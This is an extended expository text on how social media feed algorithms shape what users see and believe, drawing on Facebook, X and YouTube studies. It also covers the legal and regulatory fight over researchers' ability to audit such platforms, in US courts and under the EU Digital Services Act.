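Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Karahalios, Hamilton and Sandvig were among the co-authors. The researchers used quotas to make the group resemble the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income, though just over half worked or studied at the University of Illinois. All but one used Facebook at least once a day.

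The researchers first asked each participant whether a public story posted by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in the participant's own News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40, or 62.5 per cent, thought it would, and did not know that Facebook filtered posts. If they missed something, they supposed that they had scrolled too quickly or had not visited often enough. Ignorance of the filter was evidently common, but the exact percentage is not a reliable estimate for Facebook users in general. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and this sample was not random.

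Participants then used FeedVis, a program the researchers wrote, to compare two columns. One showed the posts that had appeared in their feed over the past week or less. The other showed everything their friends had posted, with the omitted posts on a white background. As with the hotel discounts, the comparison didn't require anyone to define the right feed.

The length of the second column astonished many of the unaware participants. They also discovered that they had misjudged people they knew. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. One participant said of a woman whose posts never appeared, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person." Others had concluded that friends had dropped them over politics. Eslami and colleagues suggest that whenever a Facebook developer adjusts a setting, "someone somewhere wrongly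 starts to believe themselves to be unloved".

Of the feed studies described here, this one bears most directly on naturalisation. Unlike the Occupy protesters, who blamed Twitter for a missing hashtag, these users blamed their friends or themselves for missing posts because they did not know that an algorithm chose what appeared in their feeds.

Like most users of Trends, the 25 had never known about the rule, so they had not forgotten it in Bowker and Star's sense. Familiarity did not seem to affect awareness. Eslami and colleagues found no noticeable difference between long-standing and newer members, though long-standing members should have been less aware if years of use made people stop noticing the filter. The number of friends a person had, and the share of their posts that got through, did not matter either.

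The aware participants were more active on the site. They used Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the unaware. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Twelve of the 15 aware participants had noticed that they saw much more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that nobody with hundreds of friends could see everything. Activity may have led to awareness, but the reverse is also possible, because people who know about a filter have a reason to look for its settings.

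Many participants, whether or not they had known about the filter, were annoyed by what they saw in FeedVis. They were angriest about having missed posts from close friends and family. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, participants moved 43 per cent of their friends into a different category, such as from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown". But when they looked at 20 individual posts, ten shown and ten hidden, they moved only 17 per cent, or three or four posts each. Much of what Facebook had hidden was birthday greetings and comments between other people. By the end, more than half of the participants had come to appreciate the filter.

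Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-five said they had changed how they used Facebook. Many had begun sorting posts by date, and ten were choosing more carefully whose posts to "like" or whose pages to visit. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. The changes were self-reported, and the study had no control group, so some participants might have changed their habits anyway.

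The participants who kept the filter after seeing what it removed no longer took it for granted. They knew that Facebook had made a choice, and on the whole they accepted it. This may disappoint critics who hope that exposing an encoded assumption will make people reject it.

### Folk theories

Once people know that a system selects what they see, they start guessing how. A folk theory is a user's own informal explanation of how a system works. The idea is older than social media. An ordinary thermostat only switches the heating on and off, but in the 1980s the anthropologist Willett Kempton found that some Americans thought of it as a valve, and believed that turning it up further would heat the house faster. Even with this theory, they managed to keep warm.

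The aware participants in the Facebook study had several such theories. Some thought that liking or commenting on a friend's posts made more of them appear, and one ignored certain people to make them disappear from the feed. Another believed that Facebook showed a fixed number of friends, so that unfollowing one made room for somebody new. Another participant thought that a picture posted without a comment would reach fewer people. A few commented on their own posts to spread them further.

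People act on these theories whether or not they are true. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures. The pictures appeared so often because other users liked them and the software favoured popular posts. As with the missing friends, users attributed an effect of the ranking to other people's behaviour.

Users' theories about an algorithm can also change it. Bucher (2016) calls the ways people imagine and experience these systems the "algorithmic imaginary", and argues that such ideas help to shape Facebook's algorithm. This is plausible because the software learns from what users do. If enough people stop liking posts they enjoy because they fear getting too many similar ones, their likes become a worse guide to what they enjoy.

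People who have a folk theory of how a feed works can therefore still take a great deal for granted. A user may know that Facebook favours posts with many comments, and have a clever way to get more of them, without ever asking whether comments are a good measure of what deserves attention.

### What users of X notice

Two later experiments on X, mainly about political opinion, also give some indirect evidence of users' awareness of the algorithm. In 2023, X gave its users two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, while "For you" showed an algorithm's selection. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that 24 per cent of their participants were using the time-ordered feed before the experiment. Those participants had switched from the default, so they presumably knew that both feeds existed. The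 other 76 per cent were on the default "For you" feed. They may not have known about the alternative, or they may have known and preferred the algorithm's selection.

In the other experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder some participants' feeds for a week and then asked whether the extension had affected their experience. Most participants, 74.2 per cent, had noticed nothing, but this figure includes the control groups, whose feeds had not been reordered. Those who did report a change tended to guess wrongly what it was, which is a better indication that people failed to notice the reordering.

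Knowing that a feed is ranked is thus different from noticing that the ranking has changed. X told everybody through its labels that the feed was ranked, but a change in the ranking is much harder to see because users have nothing to compare their current feed with.

### Facebook in time order during the 2020 election

In 2020, Meta worked with academics on several experiments around the US presidential election. Talia Stroud, a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, led the outside team. UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) states that Meta could not censor the findings and that the lead academic authors had the final say over what they wrote. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, praised the work as rigorous. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020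 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that he also said Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

The ranking experiment, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science*, ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Meta invited users through a notice at the top of their feeds, and about 23,000 took part on Facebook, with a parallel group on Instagram. The researchers randomly assigned some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranked feed. Participants answered up to five surveys and shared data about what they saw and did.

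Switching to a time-ordered feed had a large effect on what people saw. Iyer reports that on Facebook it had almost half as much uncivil content as the ranked feed, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the feed and posts from politically opposing sources from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent, while the share from moderate and mixed sources rose. People with the time-ordered feed also spent less time on the platforms.

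The researchers found no significant effect on opinions about issues, knowledge of the news, turnout or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Guess said in a release from Princeton's school of public affairs that there was "limited evidence" that the platforms' effects on users' experience had carried over to political attitudes (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

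Two companion experiments had similar results. One removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 people. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures chosen in advance.

Ranking may still affect political opinion despite these results. Three months may be too short to change adults' politics, especially during an election that people were already arguing about. Participants could also get political information from television, newspapers and friends. And the experiment changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm had already selected the posts those friends chose to share. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social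 media*, an audit of Twitter, adds that ranking can change what people write. If politicians have learned to post angry messages because Facebook's ranking favors them, a user who switches to time order will still see those messages, but in a different order.

These experiments measured exposure and opinion, so they provide no evidence about naturalisation. A person could take the ranking for granted and hold the same politics whichever feed they saw.

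### Sixty-three emergency changes

The comparison itself also had a problem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, many of them to slow false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although the ranked feed was their control condition.

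Only some of the measures have been described publicly. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo he helped write. One, "proportional demotion", reduced a post's distribution according to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that the post broke a rule. A post rated 30 per cent likely to be incitement lost 30 per cent of its reach. Other measures demoted posts that contained keywords about election fraud, or publishers that Facebook had rated low for quality. Facebook withdrew several of these measures at the end of November or in early December, then restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

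Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to measure how often people viewed news from untrustworthy outlets. These outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24 per cent after election day, 3 November.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one, or about 59 items for every 100. (This is the same result as "over two-thirds more", with the ranked feed as the baseline.) The fall began 40 days into the 91-day experiment. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure by 24 per cent from then on, the figure without them would have been roughly 68, and the difference between the feeds 32 per cent. If the cut had applied throughout the experiment, the figure without it would have been about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), and the difference 22 per cent.

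This calculation assumes that the measures caused the whole fall and did not affect the time-ordered feed. The two studies also defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect. On these figures, even allowing for the objection, the ranked feed probably did show less untrustworthy material than the time-ordered feed, but by less than the published number.

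The objection matters more for how far the result applies. The experiment compared time order with a ranking that Facebook had adjusted for an emergency, so it does not show how the ordinary ranking would have affected anyone's opinions. The researchers stand by their results and say they had warned that the findings were more complicated than Meta suggested. They had registered their plans in advance, as Bagchi and colleagues observe, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Facebook has since changed its algorithm again, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports.

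### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiment only took ranking away from people who were used to it. Because X has two tabs, Gauthier and colleagues could also test the opposite change, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

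The results depended on where people had started.

| Outcome | Began in time order, stayed | Began in time order, switched to algorithm | Began on algorithm, stayed | Began on algorithm, switched to time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
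| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on these questions. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 5 per cent of the others. People who switched away from it hardly changed, and a small sample does not explain this, because about three times as many participants had started on the algorithm. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

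To see why, the researchers had some participants install an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithmic feed contained more political content, and conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. Posts from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 per cent, while posts from political activists rose from 22 to 27 per cent. Posts in the algorithmic feed also averaged nearly five times as many likes.

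The lasting effect seems to come from the "follow" button. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's time-ordered feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed in time order. If they had turned the algorithm off at that point, they would still have received posts from the people they had found through it.

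So some of the algorithm's effect on what people see can last after it is turned off. The evidence that its effect on opinions also lasts is less direct. To test that directly, researchers would have to turn the algorithm on for some people, turn it off again and survey them later. Gauthier and colleagues instead infer it from long-term users of the algorithm, whose views did not change when it was turned off. Those users might differ in character from people who had chosen the chronological feed. The result held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that they could not measure traits such as a desire for control.

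The finding may explain the Facebook result. By 2020 most participants had used a ranked feed for years, and had joined groups and followed pages partly because Facebook had shown them those groups and pages. Removing the ranking would leave the groups and pages in place. In an experiment that removed these as well, researchers asked people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Deactivation reduced self-reported votes for Trump, though the estimate missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested the effect of switching the ranking on for Facebook users, who follow more of their own acquaintances and whose choices of whom to add may be less influenced by the algorithm.

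Although this is a study of opinion, it suggests how naturalisation might work in a feed. A person's list of followed accounts looks like a record of personal taste, and X treats it as one. If the algorithm helped shape the list, its selection has become part of what the user would call his own choice. The experiment did not measure whether users see it that way.

The effect on X may also not be typical. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, and opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents. The effect might be different with an algorithm that had another slant or an audience that had other politics.

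### Moving hostile posts up and down

X's algorithm differs from chronological order in many ways at once, so nobody can say which difference affects users. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed more precisely, moving only posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts.

Their extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. In one experiment the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. The whole process took about three seconds. The treatment began after three days of unchanged feeds and lasted a week.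 In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people finished the study.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but the uncertainty is wide. The true effect for the first group could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

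The two studies of X are compatible, although only Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on feelings towards the other party. Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed as X had built it, whereas Piccardi and colleagues deliberately changed one part of it. Their result shows that ranking can influence these feelings within a week. It does not show how much X's own ranking was already influencing them, and it has little to do with whether users regarded the feed as natural.

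The gentler feed also depends on encoded assumptions. Somebody had to decide that a post must show at least four of the eight attitudes to count as hostile. A platform that adopted the method would ask users to trust that judgement instead of the one behind its existing feed.

### Sock puppets and real viewers on YouTube

Researchers long disagreed about whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme videos, partly because they used different methods. In a typical audit, a fake account, or "sock puppet", watches some political videos and then clicks on whatever YouTube recommends. Several such audits found slanted recommendations. Studies of real viewers found that people's viewing did not become more extreme over time, and that those who watched extreme videos also visited extreme websites, which suggests that they were looking for such videos.

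Both findings can be true. Suppose a sock puppet with a far-right viewing history gets 30 far-right videos in its next 100 recommendations. An auditor will reasonably report that YouTube recommends far-right videos. But if a real person with the same history then chooses 45 far-right videos out of 100, the recommendations are moderate compared with what that person wants. Neither study can make this comparison, because the audit has no data on real viewers' choices and the study of viewers has none on recommendations.

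Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined real people's browsing records with bots. From the records of a large panel of Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, they took 125 viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos, and gave each one to four bots. All four first watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of these three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the home page.

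On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that followed the real person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A test with far-left histories gave similar results.

In a second experiment, bots with a history of watching far-right videos switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, though a few remained on the home page after 90. The effect of past viewing on YouTube's sidebar apparently fades faster than the effect of a list of followed accounts on X.

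The method has a weakness that the X experiment helps to expose. It counts the gap between the real person's viewing and the recommendations as the person's own preference. Yet that person had been using YouTube for some time, and may have found a favourite channel through a recommendation years earlier. Because all four bots begin with the same history, the design cannot detect how the history came about. It shows that following the recommender from that point on would moderate a far-right viewer's diet, which is less than showing that the recommender had never contributed to it. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos, and nobody can now test the older version. (The bots watched at high speed, and the researchers scored whole channels rather than single videos, so some error is likely.)

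Studies can also disagree because they use different puppets. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, 60 in each of six political groups. Equal groups are useful for comparing kinds of viewer, but an average over them does not represent YouTube's actual audience. In the records that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used, about 1 per cent of histories were dominated by far-right news and two-thirds were almost entirely centrist. Many earlier audits did not model a viewer at all. *Systematic review*, which covers research on YouTube and problematic content, found that most studies had followed chains of recommendations from a starting video without taking personal history into account.

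Studies that use bots can measure only exposure. To study opinion, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* gave real people a series of political videos, with four recommendations after each. In one version, three of the four recommendations agreed with the video just watched, and in the other, the four were evenly split. The slanted version did little to polarise people, but they watched at most five videos in one sitting, so the result does not settle what happens over years.

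### What X's published code reveals

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) says no other very large platform had released so much. The most informative part was a short file about the formula that orders the feed. The software predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions, such as liking a post or replying to it, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and a reply that the post's author responded to had 150 times the weight of a like.

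The weights make a considerable difference. Suppose that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. For post B, both chances are 2 per cent. Taking only likes and replies into account:

- Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.002 × 27 = 0.154
- Post B: 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 27 = 0.56

Post B scores much higher than post A, although the user is five times as likely to press "like" on post A. An angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. Anyone reading the formula could see its assumption that a post people answer deserves more attention than one they merely approve of. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", so users could see less of some things.

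Readers can misread even a short file. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, repeated an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Since a like was worth half a retweet, a reply would then be worth 54 likes, twice the figure in the later audit.

The bigger limitation is that the formula works on predictions, and the release did not include the trained model, the full set of inputs or the data behind them. Reading code has limits in any large system, as an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows here. They ran it a few months after the release and found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted news organisations. The formula has no term for party or for news. The slant may have come from who replies to what, from the model's training or from some part that Twitter kept back, and we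 cannot tell which from the published code. The weights also go out of date, and Twitter had already changed the file once by the time the Knight Institute wrote about it.

X released a new version of its algorithm's source code on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the new version replaced hand-written features with a model based on Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, and that Musk promised monthly updates. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the published code and its documentation, explains that the feed combines posts from followed accounts with posts found elsewhere on X, and ranks both by a weighted sum of predicted engagement. The basic assumption is therefore still public. Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* reports that the exact weights were not published, so outsiders can learn less about the weighting from this release than from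 the old one. Removing hand-written features also removed rules that a person could have inspected, much as learned face detectors replaced readable definitions of skin.

Auditors can still use the code to decide what to test. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer describes a step that guesses the viewer's gender and gives the guess a confidence score. The step's presence does not show that it causes men and women to get different posts. An auditor could test this with sock puppets if X allowed it, but the company has been in dispute with outside researchers over access to its data.

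## The lawsuit over testing websites, and researchers' access to data

A researcher who tests a website with false accounts usually breaks the site's terms of service, and many sites also forbid scraping. In the United States, breaking these terms could have been a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from the 1980s, punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. It covers practically every computer on the internet. A first offence can bring a year in prison, and later ones up to ten.

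The Act does not mention terms of service, but prosecutors could argue that a website's owner decides who has authorisation, so a visitor who breaks the owner's terms is unauthorised. They made this argument against a woman who had made a false Myspace account to bully her daughter's teenage classmate. The jury acquitted her of the more serious charge but convicted her of a lesser one for breaking Myspace's terms, and the judge threw out that conviction. The same argument would have applied to somebody checking whether a property site hid listings from Black customers.

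### Who sued, and what they planned to test

In June 2016, Sandvig and Karahalios sued the US Attorney General. The other plaintiffs were Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, and First Look Media Works, which published the news site *The Intercept*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented them. They sued the government rather than a website because they wanted to remove the threat of prosecution.

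*Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the audits that Sandvig and Karahalios planned. They wanted to know whether property websites discriminate by race. They were writing bots that would each pose as several users, browse in ways associated with people of a particular race, and search for homes. The bots would record the listings displayed so that the researchers could compare the results for each kind of user.

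Mislove and Wilson wanted to test how hiring websites rank candidates. They planned to collect a random sample of real job seekers' profiles as a baseline, then use false employer accounts to see how the software ranked people. They would also invent job seekers who differed in race, gender or age, and have them apply for invented jobs. Each job's title would warn real applicants that the job did not exist.

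The plaintiffs relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They argued that scraping is a way of recording public information, and that a false profile is protected speech if it harms nobody. The second claim had some support in a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that the government could not punish a man merely for lying about a military medal. They also claimed a right to publish their results, because some sites' terms forbid users to criticise the site.

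The government replied that private websites may choose whom to admit, and that nobody had threatened the researchers. An official swore that he did not expect the Justice Department to prosecute harmless research of this kind. Judge John Bates was not satisfied, observing that "many things that we do not expect in fact come to pass". The researchers had already done some similar work without being charged, but Mislove later testified that he worried about the possible risk to his students.

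### What the court decided in 2018 and 2020

Bates compared a public website to a food truck on the National Mall in Washington, rejecting the view that it is just like private land. The police cannot arrest a customer for reading the menu or for telling people in the queue that the food is terrible, but they can arrest somebody who breaks into the truck at night.

He then interpreted the Act as concerning which information a person obtains, regardless of purpose or method. He reasoned that anyone may look at a public web page, so scraping it only uses information the visitor could already see, and a bot is a tool for doing this faster. The housing study was therefore not a crime under the Act, and Sandvig and Karahalios had no claim left.

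Bates thought the Act did cover creating false accounts on hiring sites, because an account gives access to pages that a casual visitor cannot see. But Mislove and Wilson had made a plausible case that punishing them for such accounts would violate their freedom of speech, so he let that claim continue and dismissed the others. The lawsuit kept Sandvig's name, although his study was no longer part of it.

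Two years later, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Bates changed his mind about the accounts in *Sandvig v. Barr*. He now held that a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by bypassing an "authentication gate", a barrier that checks whether the user is the person entitled to the information. A researcher who signs up as an invented job seeker and logs in with the password she chose doesn't bypass a gate, because the site gives an account to anyone who asks. She would bypass one if she logged in with a real job seeker's password.

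Bates gave several reasons for reading the Act narrowly. Terms of service are long and changeable, and hardly anyone reads them, so they give poor warning of what could send a person to prison. Enforcing them through criminal law would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". And when a criminal law is ambiguous, courts prefer the reading that favours the accused.

In his ruling of 27 March 2020, Bates therefore found that the planned research was not a crime under the Act. He did not decide whether there is a constitutional right to audit a website, because the research was legal without First Amendment protection, and he dismissed the case as moot. The plaintiffs' lawyers, in the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Sandvig v. Barr*, call the ruling a victory but also "just one judge's opinion", with no court order to back it.

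Bates also did not decide whether it would be a crime for the hiring study's researchers to use borrowed business details to get an employer's account. Wilson had once done this on CareerBuilder, and he and Mislove promised not to do it again. Employers see the ranked lists of candidates, so an auditor may be unable to study the rankings on a site that admits only employers it has verified.

### Van Buren and the risks that remain

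The Supreme Court considered the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using his own valid login. In a brief to the Court, the ACLU argued that the Act should not cover violations of computer-use policies, including websites' terms of service, and described how such terms discourage civil rights testing online.

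In June 2021, the Court ruled by six votes to three that Van Buren had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, and Van Buren was entitled to use this database, however bad his reason. This supports Bates's view that purpose doesn't matter. But the Court declined to decide whether a contract or policy can put information off limits or whether only technical barriers can, and the hiring study depended on that question.

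In May 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors that making fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify charges. Academics in the United States now seem unlikely to be prosecuted, although the department could withdraw the policy.

A lawsuit from the website is a more realistic danger. Bates noted that breaking a site's terms may still have consequences under civil law. In 2022 a court found that hiQ, a company that analysed LinkedIn profiles, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through false accounts created by its hired workers. Sandvig and colleagues had preferred paid human testers in 2014, partly to avoid legal trouble, but the hiQ ruling suggests that paying testers offers little protection against a contract claim if they pretend to be somebody else.

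A website can also send a researcher a letter withdrawing permission to visit. Bates left open whether returning to the site after such a letter could be a crime, even if its pages are public.

The site's simplest response is to delete the auditor's false accounts. The researchers never asked the court to prevent this, and it can ruin an audit. Suppose an auditor runs 100 false accounts for each of two groups, and the site's software removes 10 from one group and 40 from the other, whose browsing looks more automated. The remaining accounts may no longer be comparable, so a difference in what the site shows them could come from the deletions.

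### How platforms withdrew access

A company can keep researchers out without relying on criminal law. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023), describe how Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected advertisements from volunteers' browsers. Facebook also made changes to its software interfaces that broke auditing tools, and threatened to sue researchers who scraped its site.

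Other companies' official channels turned out to be temporary. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow popular posts. As Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) points out, researchers had depended on schemes that platforms ran voluntarily. (Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator.)

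Browser tools are also limited technically, because they work mainly on desktop computers. According to a figure cited by Imana and colleagues, 98.3 per cent of Facebook users use its phone app. Even if a court ruling protected every browser extension, researchers could not use them to collect most of what people see on their phones.

### Applying for data under Article 40

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Article 40 creates two routes, one for public data and one for data that only the company holds. Both are for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and fundamental rights.

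The second route has the following steps:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, this has to come first, and a researcher who needs only public data applies directly to the platform.
2. Otherwise, the researcher applies through an online portal run by the European Commission. The application must identify the data and explain how the researcher will keep it secure. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from Croatia's communications regulator, adds that applicants must disclose who is paying for the project and promise to publish the results.
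3. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides whether the applicant qualifies and whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Researchers can apply in their own country, but the coordinator where the platform is based makes the final decision. For many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland.
4. The coordinator sends an approved request to the platform. Within 15 days the platform may ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information. It must then propose another way to meet the request.
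5. The coordinator rules on any proposed changes, and the platform provides the data.

The Commission adopted the detailed rules for this route in July 2025, and they came into force on 29 October. That day the European Board for Digital Services (2025), which brings together the national coordinators, announced that the coordinators would begin assessing applications.

Progress has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them. The roundtable was meant to help launch the first requests to platforms. A new procedure needs time, but the researchers behind many earlier audits did not ask anyone for permission. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) offer advice based on their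 own early application, which was rejected.

### The fine against X

The Commission has done more to enforce the route for public data. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. News reports concentrated on X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, but the decision also covered researchers' access to data. Among other things, the Commission objected that X's terms forbade even eligible researchers to scrape public posts. It treated the term itself as a breach of the law, whereas the researchers in the United States had argued only that breaking such a term should not be a crime.

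In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, which covers researchers' access to data. X has six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), so the deadline falls in January 2027.

X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced that the American government wanted to join the case on their side. The government objects that the EU is reaching beyond its territory and that the Commission held Musk personally liable, along with companies of his that have nothing to do with X. The next day, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission had "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

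The American objections don't address whether X gave researchers enough data. If the court annulled the decision because the Commission had fined the wrong companies, Article 40 would still apply to X. A ruling on territory could do more damage to researchers' access, because most of the platforms researchers want to study are American.

### Privacy, gaming and trade secrets

Platforms have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing data with researchers. Facebook has argued that European privacy law limits what it can share, and people who write to their friends have not agreed to appear in a study. The concern about consent applies even when volunteers share their own feeds, since a feed consists mostly of other people's posts. It is much weaker for advertisements, which companies pay to show to strangers.

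Researchers can sometimes protect privacy with little loss to their work. Imana and colleagues propose that an auditor send the platform a trial post or advertisement and a list of people whose race or gender the auditor knows. The platform would return the relevance scores its software gives the item for those people, with random noise added to protect their privacy, a method called differential privacy. For one test of bias in job advertisements, they calculate that the noise would require about four times as many people, and never more than 6.34 times as many. That increase is manageable unless the group under study is small.

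Article 40 avoids most of the gaming risk of publishing a formula, because it gives data only to researchers whom a regulator has approved. Those researchers still have to publish their findings, and a finding about what a ranking rewards could help someone exploit the ranking. That risk may justify leaving some details out of a paper, but it is a poor reason to refuse the study.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, since the information most valuable to a competitor may also be what the public most needs. American Airlines could have called the criteria behind its booking screen a trade secret. Article 40 lets a platform raise this objection but leaves the decision to a regulator, which is better than letting the company decide. The regulator, though, needs to understand the software well enough to tell a real secret from an excuse.

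The greatest weakness of data supplied by a platform is that the platform decides what to record. If it keeps no log of the posts its software filtered out, a researcher cannot find out what users missed, and the company can truthfully say it does not have the data. Supplied data can also be wrong. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a data set it had given to academics left out about half of its American users, those with no clear political leaning. A researcher in Italy had noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published.

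That error came to light because there was something to compare the data with. An auditor could likewise check the scores that Imana and colleagues want by also buying a few advertisements, a step they recommended for Meta's outside reviewer. Access to a platform's data therefore makes independent testing more useful but does not replace it.

### How much of the 2014 proposal became law

Sandvig and colleagues proposed "regulation toward auditability", which included a permanent observatory and exceptions to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for audits in the public interest. They also wanted scholarly associations to weigh a website's terms against the benefits of a study, instead of requiring researchers to obey the terms.

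Judges and prosecutors granted American researchers part of the first demand, but without the exception for audits that researchers had asked for. That exception could also have protected them from civil lawsuits. A US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have required platforms with at least 25 million monthly users to give data to researchers approved by the National Science Foundation. It was still a proposal when Imana and colleagues wrote about it in 2023.

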